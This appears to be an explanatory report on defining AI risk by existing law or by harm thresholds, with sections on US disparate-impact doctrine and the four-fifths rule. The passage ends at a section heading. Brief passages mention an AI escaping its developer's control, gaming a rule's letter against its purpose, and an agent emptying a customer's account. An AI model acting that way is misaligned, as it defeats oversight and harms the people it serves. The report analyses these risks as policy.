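# Defining AI risk by what is already illegal, and the harms this leaves out

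## What it means to define AI risk by what is already unlawful

Laws, contracts and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) may require a developer to test a system, report an incident or withdraw a product, but only once the system is dangerous enough or has done enough harm. The point at which a definition triggers such a duty is its threshold. Drafters set it in two main ways. A law-based definition applies only if the conduct is, or would be, unlawful under some other existing law. A harm-based definition applies when a stated kind and degree of harm occurs or is likely, whether or not any other law forbids the conduct.

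Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered only "unlawful differential treatment or impact", wording that appears in a later amending bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, instead defines risk by the scale of harm. It concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill in its final weeks, lists the resulting duties. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce the risk. If the harm occurs, they must report it to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within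 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Many definitions combine the two methods, relying partly on harm and partly on existing law. SB 53's harm figures apply only if the model has done one of a few listed things. Two of these, giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction and escaping its developer's control, require no crime. But the statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so its mostly harm-based definition depends partly on other law. Companies combine the methods too. SB 53 requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that company usage policies commonly forbid customers to use a model to break the law.

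A harm-based duty is also law once a legislature enacts it. A developer that hides a catastrophic incident from California breaks the law, just as a lender that discriminates does. The two kinds of duty differ in what triggers them. To find out whether a law-based duty applies, a compliance officer has to answer a question under a second law, such as whether a court would call a practice discrimination. For a harm-based duty, the officer has to estimate or count the harm instead.

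Several terms from safety engineering, discrimination law and criminal law recur in these definitions:

- A **hazard** is a source of possible harm, before any harm has happened. A chatbot that can give working instructions for a nerve agent is a hazard even if nobody has yet asked it for them.
- **Risk** is how likely a harm is, combined with how severe it would be.
- A **protected characteristic** is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The list varies from statute to statute. In US credit law it includes marital status and income from public assistance.
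- **Disparate treatment** means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.
- **Disparate impact** means that a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group and lacks sufficient justification. It requires no intent.
- The **mental element** of a crime is the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove: intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence.

### One lending model in three versions

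Imagine a lender that uses a model to decide who gets a car loan. In version (a), the model takes the applicant's race as an input and marks down members of one group.

In version (b), the model is not given anyone's race. It rejects people who have moved home more than twice in three years, and most of the people it rejects for this belong to one racial group. Nobody at the lender chose the variable for that reason; the model began using it when engineers trained it on old loans. The variable somewhat predicts repayment, but another would predict it equally well and exclude far fewer members of that group.

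In version (c), the model rejects people who type their names in lower case, because of a fluke in the training data. These people come from every race, sex and age group in the usual proportions, and they repay as reliably as anyone else.

US law clearly covers version (a). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the federal statute on discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars creditors from considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction unless another law permits or requires it.

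For version (b), the answer changed on 21 July 2026. Until then, Regulation B contained an "effects test". A neutral practice that fell disproportionately on a protected group could be unlawful without any intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet by less unequal means. The lender in version (b) would have had trouble passing that test, because a better variable was available. The CFPB removed the test in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), after concluding that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Neutral criteria now breach the regulation only where they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on a protected ground. The lender had no such intention, so the same model, turning away the same people, no longer exposes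 it to a claim under Regulation B.

Other laws still cover version (b) in some cases. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the new rule, writes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other home-related loans under the federal Fair Housing Act, and that some state laws may allow such claims over car loans and credit cards. Whether version (b) is unlawful therefore depends partly on the type of credit and where the borrower lives, even though the pattern of exclusion is the same.

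Version (c) is lawful under these rules. A creditor "may consider any information obtained" as long as it does not use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis, and typing in lower case is not a prohibited basis. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, describes similar automated decisions, which sort people into groups such as dog owners and video gamers, or by signals such as mouse movements that no human observer could interpret. She finds that discrimination law in North America and Europe does not protect these groups unless someone can link them to a protected group, which is rarely possible. A person in such a group can lose the same loan or job as a victim of racial discrimination.

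Wachter wants the law to cover these groups but concedes that they fit its existing rationale badly. People who type in lower case have no history of oppression and no shared identity, and a lender that rejects them does not think them inferior. She bases her case instead on people's control over their lives. They can plan around stable, visible criteria, such as good grades for a university place, but not around criteria they never learn of.

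A harm-based threshold would classify the three versions differently. If a legislature required lenders to review any model that refuses credit to many people on grounds unrelated to repayment, the rule would cover version (c) but might well miss version (b), where the variable does help predict repayment. Harm-based definitions also have gaps, which depend on the harm the drafters had in mind. The drafters would also have to decide how many people count as "many" and how weak a link to repayment counts as none.

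### Reasons to use existing law

The main attraction of a law-based definition is that existing law already settles many questions of this kind. Lenders have worked under ECOA since the 1970s. Their lawyers and compliance departments know it, and a new AI duty with the same boundary would give them fair notice of what to avoid. Uncertainty can also hurt borrowers. One of the CFPB's stated worries about disparate-impact liability was that lenders might drop policies that would have made credit cheaper because they were unsure how those policies would affect protected groups.

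Kolt and colleagues make the fullest argument from legitimacy. Their subject is "legal alignment", the design of AI systems that themselves follow the law, but much of their reasoning also applies to thresholds. In a democracy, elected legislators make the law through a procedure that the public can watch and influence, whereas private companies write most of the rules that now govern AI models. People who disagree about whether an action is right can often still agree on how to find out whether it is lawful. Courts have also tested legal rules in real disputes, and their precedents provide detail that a company's principles lack. For example, Kolt and colleagues point to an instruction to "uphold fairness" that is explained by only a handful of short scenarios.

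A law-based definition therefore spares regulators and companies from making new moral choices. An official who wanted to act on version (c) would have to decide that lower-case typists deserve protection, and then whether dog owners and gamers do too. Many people would rather have a legislature make those decisions than an agency or a product team whose policy applies to millions of users.

These are good reasons for counting unlawful conduct as a risk, but weaker reasons for counting nothing else, as a purely law-based definition does. Congress did not decide that lenders may reject applicants who type in lower case; it never considered the question. A statute's legitimacy does not obviously extend to what it leaves out, though a defender can fairly reply that the legislature is free to fill the gaps. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with law as a "lower bound" that other safeguards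 should supplement. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) goes further and disputes that law is a stable stand-in for a society's values, since legal systems conflict with one another. It adds that an AI system trained to satisfy the letter of a rule may defeat the rule's purpose by finding the closest permitted way to reach the same result.

### How a law-based definition can fail

The simplest failure occurs when no rule exists, as in version (c). New technology makes this more likely because legislators tend to respond to a harm after it appears. Kolt and colleagues discuss this lag as the "pacing problem". They argue that law-abiding AI systems could reduce large-scale harms, such as price-fixing between algorithms, but only if the law already targets the conduct.

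An existing rule may also contain an element that a machine cannot meet. Most serious crimes have a mental element, and Kolt and colleagues warn that concepts such as intent do not necessarily suit AI systems. If an AI agent empties a customer's account and no person meant it to, the customer has lost the money, but there may be no theft for a law-based definition to cover. California's drafters tried to avoid this problem for a few crimes by asking whether the conduct would have been criminal if a human had committed it. The same problem arises outside criminal law. Opponents of the CFPB's rule told the agency that intentional discrimination is hard to prove and that AI-driven credit models make disparate-impact claims more important. Supporters answered that deliberate proxies remain illegal. That answer addresses a lender that hides its motive, but in version (b) there is no such motive.

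The law can also narrow. In an earlier bulletin the CFPB had reaffirmed that disparate impact "remains applicable" under ECOA, but in 2026 it took the opposite view, ending a position that regulators had held for about 50 years. If a separate AI statute had defined lending risk as a breach of Regulation B, that statute would have narrowed on the same day, without any legislator voting on AI. Enforcement can shrink too. The Federal Trade Commission, another US consumer protection agency, has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Kolt and colleagues consider it a strength that a standard tied to law updates whenever legislators or courts change the law. Such changes can also widen a definition. In May 2026 Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its fair housing law, and a definition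 tied to that law would have widened with it. But a drafter who ties an AI rule to existing law gives up control over what the rule covers.

Finally, nobody may know whether conduct is unlawful until a court rules. Congress passed ECOA in 1974, and the Supreme Court has still not decided whether the act allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB's new reading faces at least two lawsuits, including one that the National Fair Housing Alliance brought in federal court in Washington. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes another, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed in federal court in Boston on 29 October 2026. If the challengers win, version (b) may have been open to challenge under ECOA all along.

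How much the delay matters depends on the duty. A rejected borrower seeking compensation can wait for a court's judgment, with some hardship, but a developer deciding whether to test or withhold a model before release cannot. Harm-based thresholds are also uncertain, since someone has to decide whether a disaster with more than 50 victims is "foreseeable". But the answer depends largely on what the model can do and who will use it, which engineers can start to investigate before anyone is hurt.

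### Four questions for any definition

The same four questions apply to an AI statute, a military contract and a company's usage policy:

1. **What does the definition catch?** The answer includes the duty that follows, since a threshold for filing a report can reasonably be lower than a threshold for a recall.
2. **What harm falls outside it?** Some gaps are deliberate, and others exist because the drafters never thought of the case.
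3. **Who decides, and when?** The decision may belong to the developer, a customer, a regulator or a court, and it may come before release, after an injury or after years of litigation.
4. **What happens when the underlying law changes?** A law-based definition grows or shrinks with the law it refers to. A harm-based one mostly stays put, except where it borrows from other law, as SB 53 does in exempting whatever federal activity is lawful at the time.

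## Disparate impact law in the United States, 1971 to 2026

The lending rule that changed in July 2026 was part of a long dispute over how the law should treat unequal outcomes. Suppose an employer gives every applicant the same written test, and members of one racial group fail it four times as often as everyone else. For most of the period since 1971, US courts have treated such a result as unlawful unless the employer could justify the test. From 1989 to 1991, applicants had to disprove the employer's justification. The Justice Department now regards the result as, at most, evidence of a hidden intent to discriminate. Congress has rewritten the law on such results once since 1971, and judges and government lawyers made the other changes.

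### From Griggs to Inclusive Communities

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, prohibits employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this prohibition also covers some neutral rules with unequal results. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither had much to do with performing the jobs well. Although the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, the Court ruled against the company because it believed Congress had aimed the act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer could defend a requirement by showing business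 necessity, which the Court tied to job performance.

The facts made the ruling in *Griggs* easier. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel attacks much of the law built on *Griggs* but accepts that there was "at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination" at Duke Power. The company had segregated its jobs by race and imposed the written test on the day Title VII took effect. Selmi, in *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006), traces the theory to cases like this, in which seniority systems and written tests perpetuated earlier, deliberate discrimination.

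Many lower courts had applied the *Griggs* standard to constitutional claims, but in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) the Court refused to, and held that a government violates equal protection only if it discriminates intentionally. Between 1968 and 1971, 57% of black applicants to the Washington, D.C. police had failed a test of verbal ability, compared with 13% of white applicants. The plaintiffs sued in 1970, when Title VII did not yet cover public employers, so they relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. After the ruling, the same failure rates could make a test unlawful under a statute without making it unconstitutional.

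The justices added that the test also met the Title VII standard, because scores on it predicted results at the police academy. Those results came from another written exam, and the appeals court had objected that the correlation showed little more than that people who do well on one written exam do well on another. Selmi thinks the employer's record explains the outcome better than the test does. Washington had a black mayor and a police department that actively recruited black officers, and nobody gave the Court a reason to hold such a city responsible for the gap.

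*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery with mostly nonwhite cannery workers and mostly white staff in its other jobs. An appeals court had ruled that those figures were enough to make out a claim. The Supreme Court required the workers to identify the specific practice that caused the gap, reasoning that employers who could be held liable on statistics alone would adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. It also held that an employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification, after which the workers had to persuade the court that the justification failed. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress returned the burden of proving the justification to employers and wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII, but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice.

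*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) showed that an employer could also break the law by reacting to a disparity. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city threw out the results. The Supreme Court held that throwing them out was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost such a suit. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing only for himself, predicted that "the war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later.

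The Court left that conflict unresolved in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). It held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, as nearly every federal appeals court already had, but warned that liability for a statistical disparity alone would raise "serious constitutional questions". It required plaintiffs to show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, and said defendants must have leeway to explain the valid interests behind their policies.

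### The three-step test

A Title VII disparate-impact claim that reaches trial, or a motion for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), goes through three steps:

1. The worker must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
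3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

If the evidence at a step is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses, which is why Congress and the Supreme Court fought over who should carry that burden at the second step.

Suppose an employer screened job applicants with the model in version (b) of the earlier lending example, which rejects anyone who has moved more than twice in three years. Rejected applicants would have to show that this variable, and not some other part of the hiring process, produced the racial gap. The employer would then have to show that frequent moves predict poor job performance. The applicants could still win by identifying another variable that predicts equally well and excludes fewer members of their group, if the employer refused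 to use it.

A disparate impact claim against the model in version (c), which rejects people who type their names in lower case, would fail at the first step because the model affects every protected group equally. The employer would not have to justify the rule, however pointless it was.

Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", and courts have often been generous to employers. In 1979, for example, the Supreme Court considered the New York City Transit Authority's rule against employing people on methadone treatment. The plaintiffs argued that the rule fell more heavily on black applicants and workers. Selmi recounts that the justices accepted the authority's safety justification after a cursory analysis.

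### How often plaintiffs win

Two law professors have counted the outcomes of disparate-impact cases. Selmi examined 301 employment decisions by federal trial and appeals courts from selected years. Seicshnaydre (2013), in *Is Disparate Impact Having Any Impact?*, counted all 92 federal appeals court rulings she could find on disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act from 1974 to June 2013.

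| Decisions counted | Number | Plaintiffs' wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Employment, appeals courts (Selmi)** | **130** | **19%** |
| 1984–85 | 49 | 29% |
| 1994–95 | 30 | 10% |
| 1999–2001 | 51 | 16% |
| **Employment, trial courts, six years between 1983 and 2002 (Selmi)** | **171** | **25%** |
| **Housing, appeals courts (Seicshnaydre)** | **92** | **20%** |
| 1970s | 3 | 100% |
| 1980s | 15 | 47% |
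| 1990s | 23 | 13% |
| 2000s | 36 | 8% |
| 2010 to June 2013 | 15 | 13% |

Even these figures overstate plaintiffs' success, because a "win" often meant only that the case could continue. Selmi found that plaintiffs won 17% of trial-court decisions on the merits. Of the 25 wins on appeal, 15 sent the case back to a lower court. For comparison, he cites studies in which plaintiffs succeeded in about 35% of federal employment discrimination cases generally and about 50% of civil cases. In half of the 43 successful trial-court cases, plaintiffs also succeeded on a claim of intentional discrimination, so the impact theory may have added little in those cases.

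Seicshnaydre found that plaintiffs in housing cases won 8 of 19 appeals against rules that kept minority households out of an area, such as zoning that blocked apartment buildings, but only 3 of 14 against redevelopment and code-enforcement schemes that displaced existing residents. Appeals courts upheld 6 of the 18 lower-court decisions that had favoured plaintiffs, compared with 62 of the 74 that had favoured defendants.

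Win rates cannot establish that the doctrine hardly mattered, because strong claims may settle before a judge rules. Seicshnaydre gives the example of a suit over a redevelopment plan in Addison, Illinois, where Hispanic residents made up over 49% of the affected districts and 13.4% of the village. The parties settled, so her count excludes the case. Selmi doubts that settlements change his conclusions much, since defendants with strong cases settle too.

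Weak claims also lower the win rate. Many plaintiffs attach an impact claim to a suit about something else and never develop it, and Selmi found that these claims never succeed. Seicshnaydre quotes the scholars Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg, who warn that win rates are "probably the slipperiest of all judicial data".

Deterrence is even harder to see in these counts. Many of the employers who lost testing cases in the 1970s had made little or no effort to check that their tests predicted anything. Later employers did check, often with professional help, and Selmi believes this let defendants win many cases that plaintiffs would probably have won otherwise. If so, plaintiffs' win rate fell partly because the law had changed how employers behaved. But he also found that judges had become more willing to accept employers' evidence, and the counts cannot separate the two causes.

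Defendants won about three-quarters of the trial-court decisions in Selmi's sample and about four-fifths of the appeals in both studies, so a disparity has not led almost automatically to liability in court.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which described disparate-impact liability as a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. The order set a policy of eliminating this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as Epstein Becker Green's *New Executive Order Addresses Disparate Impact Liability* reports. It also directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation that includes it.

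In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court had held in 2001 that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, so the ban on unjustified disparate impact rested on agency regulations, which the department could change without Congress. The CFPB issued its credit rule in April 2026.

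Title VII was a harder target, because Congress had put disparate impact in the text. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, asked the Justice Department whether those provisions were constitutional as the commission had been applying them. The Office of Legal Counsel, which issues formal legal opinions to the executive branch, answered on 9 June 2026 that they were not. In its view, the statute survives only if courts use disparate impact to "smoke out" practices that are significantly likely to reflect intentional discrimination. It called for three corrections:

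- **Business necessity.** An employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The office would presume that common requirements are related to the job.
- **Causation.** From the first pleading onwards, plaintiffs must show that the specific practice caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- **Alternatives.** Plaintiffs must prove that an available alternative would have less impact and serve the employer equally well, counting cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement prevails.

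The first correction has the largest effect. The office's list of requirements that it presumes to be job-related includes aptitude tests and high-school graduation, which resemble the two requirements the Court struck down in *Griggs*. The office distinguishes that case by Duke Power's likely motive, but the justices had accepted that no discriminatory intent was proved. The presumption is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 act, in which Congress required employers to "demonstrate" job-relatedness after the Court had excused them from proving it.

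The opinion leaves it unclear whether the hiring version of the moving-home model would be illegal. In one passage, the office writes that only practices with no plausible relation to the job can create liability. Frequent moves might plausibly matter to the job, so the rejected applicants would lose at the second step. Elsewhere, the office treats an employer's refusal to use an equally effective alternative with less unequal results as the strongest sign that the employer's reason is a pretext. On that reasoning, the applicants might still win, provided nobody could reasonably dispute that the alternative worked as well.

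The office also attacked validation studies, which employers use to show that a test predicts or measures job performance. Federal guidelines from 1978 call for such a study when a selection procedure has a disparate impact. The office counted 34 essential items of documentation in the guidelines for a study that correlates scores with job performance, 19 for one that shows the test samples the work itself, and 25 for one that measures an underlying trait. It argued that these demands go far beyond Title VII and are so expensive that they push employers to make decisions by race instead. The complaint about paperwork has some merit, but the office would remove most of the need for evidence that a test works, while regulators could shorten the forms and still ask employers for it.

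The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed on 7 August 2026 with its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. The commissioners said they would no longer bring disparate-impact claims under the credit statute, ECOA, or discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5 of the FTC Act. They will still bring intentional-discrimination claims under ECOA.

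The decision on Section 5 matters for AI definitions because Section 5 defines what it prohibits by harm. It bans unfair practices, which Congress has limited to those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In 2020 Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, urged the agency to use this power against discriminatory algorithms. A majority of commissioners later used it against car dealers whose prices were allegedly higher on average for some groups. The dealers settled, so no court ruled on the commission's theory. The current FTC objects that Section 5 names no protected groups, covers no particular sector and contains no test for when a disparity is justified. The section's wording has not changed, but the FTC stopped applying it to this harm when the commission's membership changed.

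### What did not change

Neither an agency nor the president can repeal a statute, as Berry points out, and the 1991 text of Title VII remains in force. Supreme Court precedent still binds the lower courts, and workers can still sue. Law firms disagree about which agencies the June opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only the EEOC, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding all federal agencies. Both agree that it is not a court ruling. The opinion also does not address age discrimination, so it does not affect the Supreme Court's 2005 decision to allow disparate impact claims by older workers.

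California, New York and Texas each set their own disparate-impact rules and burdens of proof, according to Constangy's *DOJ says EEOC's disparate impact standards are unconstitutional*. An employer with offices in several states can therefore face a state-law claim in one of them over a practice that federal officials no longer investigate.

The loss of federal enforcement may still matter a good deal. The Justice Department brought many of the early testing cases, and Seicshnaydre notes that few plaintiffs can afford the statistical experts these claims often need. The 1991 act also allowed damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact alone, which makes disparate impact cases less attractive to private lawyers. Plaintiffs who do sue can expect employers to repeat the Justice Department's arguments in court, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate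 Impact Liability* (2026) advises.

### Critics and defenders

Critics argue first that the doctrine pushes employers to discriminate. To be safe from impact claims, an employer has to watch the racial results of its decisions and adjust them, and equal protection forbids adjusting them because of race. *Ricci* is their best example. Under threat of an impact lawsuit, New Haven threw out an exam because of the race of the people who passed it, even though, in the Court's view, it had no good reason to expect to lose.

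Critics also argue that the doctrine has no natural limit, because groups differ on almost everything an employer might measure. The FTC cites Gail Heriot, a law professor who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could show her a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. She reported that she had not had to pay. Critics say that if every practice has some impact, officials can choose whom to pursue. They add that many disparities begin outside the workplace, for example in schools, and that employers should not be held responsible for them.

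Defenders reply that Title VII has always covered effects as well as motives. Former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July 2026, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that since 1964 the statute has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They argue that the majority in *Ricci* reconciled the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact, and that the Justice Department relies instead on a concurrence no other justice joined. They also say that the department gave no evidence that the established reading pressures employers to make decisions based on race.

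Heriot's point is probably right, but it concerns only the first step of the legal test. An employer whose test has a disparate impact can still justify it, and counts of decided cases suggest that defendants usually win. The argument about pressure is harder to assess, because those counts leave out employers who settle early or quietly drop a useful test. *Ricci* shows that the pressure exists, but how common it is remains an empirical question, which the Justice Department's opinion does not resolve.

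Critics of disparate-impact claims would rely instead on claims of intentional discrimination, with judges alert to false excuses. Selmi, himself a critic of disparate-impact theory, gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. He argues that because lawyers expected impact claims to catch subtle discrimination, courts never developed a broad idea of intent and still look for animus or a conscious bad motive. If he is right, removing impact claims would leave workers relying on a narrower definition of intentional discrimination than courts might have developed otherwise. The former EEOC leaders think removal would leave a particular gap in automated hiring, where they call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check for unjustified barriers.

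### The Montgomery County case

The Supreme Court may soon change how plaintiffs prove intent. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective public middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, according to the Associated Press report *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (ABC News, 2026). About a decade ago the district began considering poverty levels at applicants' current schools, and the share of Asian American students admitted fell. A parents' group sued in 2020. The district now runs a lottery among pupils who score well enough on standardised tests, but pupils at more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores to enter it.

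The parents say the district designed the policy to admit more black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans, while the district says the lottery is race-neutral. Lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American pupils still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a neutral policy intentionally discriminated against it.

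The parents allege a discriminatory motive and argue that they should not lose merely because their children's group does well compared with its share of applicants. This is not a Title VII impact claim, and the Court could decide it without mentioning the three-step test.

A broad ruling for the parents could still affect employers. Under the third step of the Title VII test, an employer should replace a practice with an equally effective one that has less disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If the Court made such claims easier to bring and extended its reasoning to employment, applicants who had done well on a hiring test could sue an employer that replaced it to reduce disparate impact.

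### Borrowing the doctrine

A drafter who defines AI risk as "unlawful disparate impact" therefore has to decide whose interpretation of the law applies. Under the 1991 text and the court decisions that interpret it, the phrase covers any practice that fails the three-step test. If the federal agency enforcing the definition follows the June opinion, the phrase covers little beyond suspected intentional discrimination.

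Copying the three steps into a new AI statute, instead of referring to Title VII, would protect the definition if Congress amended Title VII. It would give less protection against court rulings on Title VII, because courts might read the copied words the same way. It would not protect against the constitutional argument, because equal protection binds the states as well as the federal government. If the Supreme Court adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's view, a state law with the older and broader test would be open to the same challenge.

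The doctrine is also hard to apply before anyone is hurt. A developer with suitable data can estimate before launch how often a model would reject members of each group, but whether the model is job-related depends on the particular job, and a court may not consider the alternatives until years later. Drafters could avoid part of this problem by letting a disparity alone trigger a modest duty, such as measuring and explaining it, and keeping penalties for practices that fail the whole test. They would then have to say how large the disparity must be, because almost every practice produces some disparity and Title VII sets no figure.

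## The four-fifths rule as a numerical test of discrimination

Drafters who need a numerical threshold for disparity usually borrow one from the 1978 federal employment guidelines. Under the four-fifths rule, an investigator calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a disparity that the employer ought to justify. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* gives the example of an employer that selects 90% of white applicants and 67% of black applicants. The impact ratio for black applicants is 67/90, or 0.74, so the employer fails the four-fifths test.

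The four-fifths rule is attractive to people who build or audit AI systems because they can calculate the ratio from headcounts alone, without waiting the years a court may need to decide whether a practice is unlawful. But no federal statute makes 0.8 the boundary of unlawful discrimination, and courts have generally declined to use it as one.

### A shortcut for busy agencies

In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) trace the rule to guidance that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official explanation for the 80% figure. The only account they found, in a later handbook for practitioners, describes it as a compromise between drafters who wanted 70% and drafters who wanted 90%. Many of the drafters would have preferred a test of statistical significance, but the commission's staff could not realistically run one.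 If the staff used the ratio as a first screen, they would need such a test only for employers that failed it.

Federal officials took up the idea in a 1974 memo on government contractors. In 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor included it in their joint Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, whose paperwork demands the Office of Legal Counsel later attacked. The EEOC was then facing up to 80,000 investigations a year, by one estimate, and its chair wanted to deal with the most serious first. In their commentary, the agencies described the rule as a way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies and said it was "not intended as a legal definition."

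Under the Guidelines, agencies may still find adverse impact at a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a ratio below 0.8 if it is based on small numbers. They may also consider whether an employer recruited heavily among minority applicants or discouraged them from applying.

The rule still gave employers a strong reason to keep their ratios above 0.8, because the agencies asked for a validation study only if a test had an adverse impact.

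In lawsuits, the ratio matters only at the first of the three steps, where workers must show a disparity. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that the rule had provided no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts", and judges usually prefer significance tests. Raghavan and Kim point out that workers can lose with a ratio below 0.8, especially if the numbers are small, and that a higher ratio does not guarantee that the employer will win.

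### Working the ratio

The ratio expresses how far apart two selection rates are, but not how easily chance could have separated them. To judge that, statisticians compare the gap with its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce in groups of that size. If the selection rates are p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants, and p is the rate for everyone combined, the gap in standard errors is:

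(p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Chance alone produces a gap of two standard errors or more about 5% of the time, and 5% is one of the cut-offs courts use.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% and 41% | 0.82 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 90% and 73% | 0.81 | 9.8 |
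| 1,000 | 97.5% and 95% | 0.97 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% and 49.8% | 0.996 | 2.8 |

The employer in the first row passes, although chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 10,000 tries. The employer in the second row fails after hiring five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from the other. If this employer had chosen eight of the twenty applicants at random, a gap at least that wide would have appeared about 65% of the time. Giving one job to the second group instead of the first would have made the ratio exactly 1. The exceptions in the Guidelines allow an agency to correct both results, but a program that only compares the ratio with 0.8 would get both wrong.

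The pairs of rates in the third and fourth rows come from Raghavan and Kim. The highly selective employer fails, although it rejects only five more people per 1,000 in the lower group than in the higher one. The other employer rejects 170 more per 1,000 and passes. This is because the rule allows a gap of up to one-fifth of the top group's selection rate, which is 20 percentage points if everyone in the top group is selected and 0.2 points if 1% are. There is some reason to flag the selective employer, since members of the lower group are a quarter less likely to get the job, but it is far from obvious that this employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

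The result also depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. In the fifth row, the ratio of pass rates is 0.97, well above the 0.8 threshold, but the failure rates are 2.5% and 5%, so members of one group fail twice as often. In an extreme case, all of the men and 80% of the women pass a test. The ratio is exactly 0.8, which satisfies the rule even though everyone who fails is a woman.

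Hiring tests that nearly everyone passes are unusual, but many automated systems act against only a few people. Suppose a bank's fraud model freezes the accounts of 1% of one group and 4% of another. The bank could compare the shares whose accounts stayed open, 99% and 96%, and report an impact ratio of 0.97. That is well above the four-fifths threshold, even though the model froze the second group's accounts at four times the rate of the first.

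### Teal and Ernst

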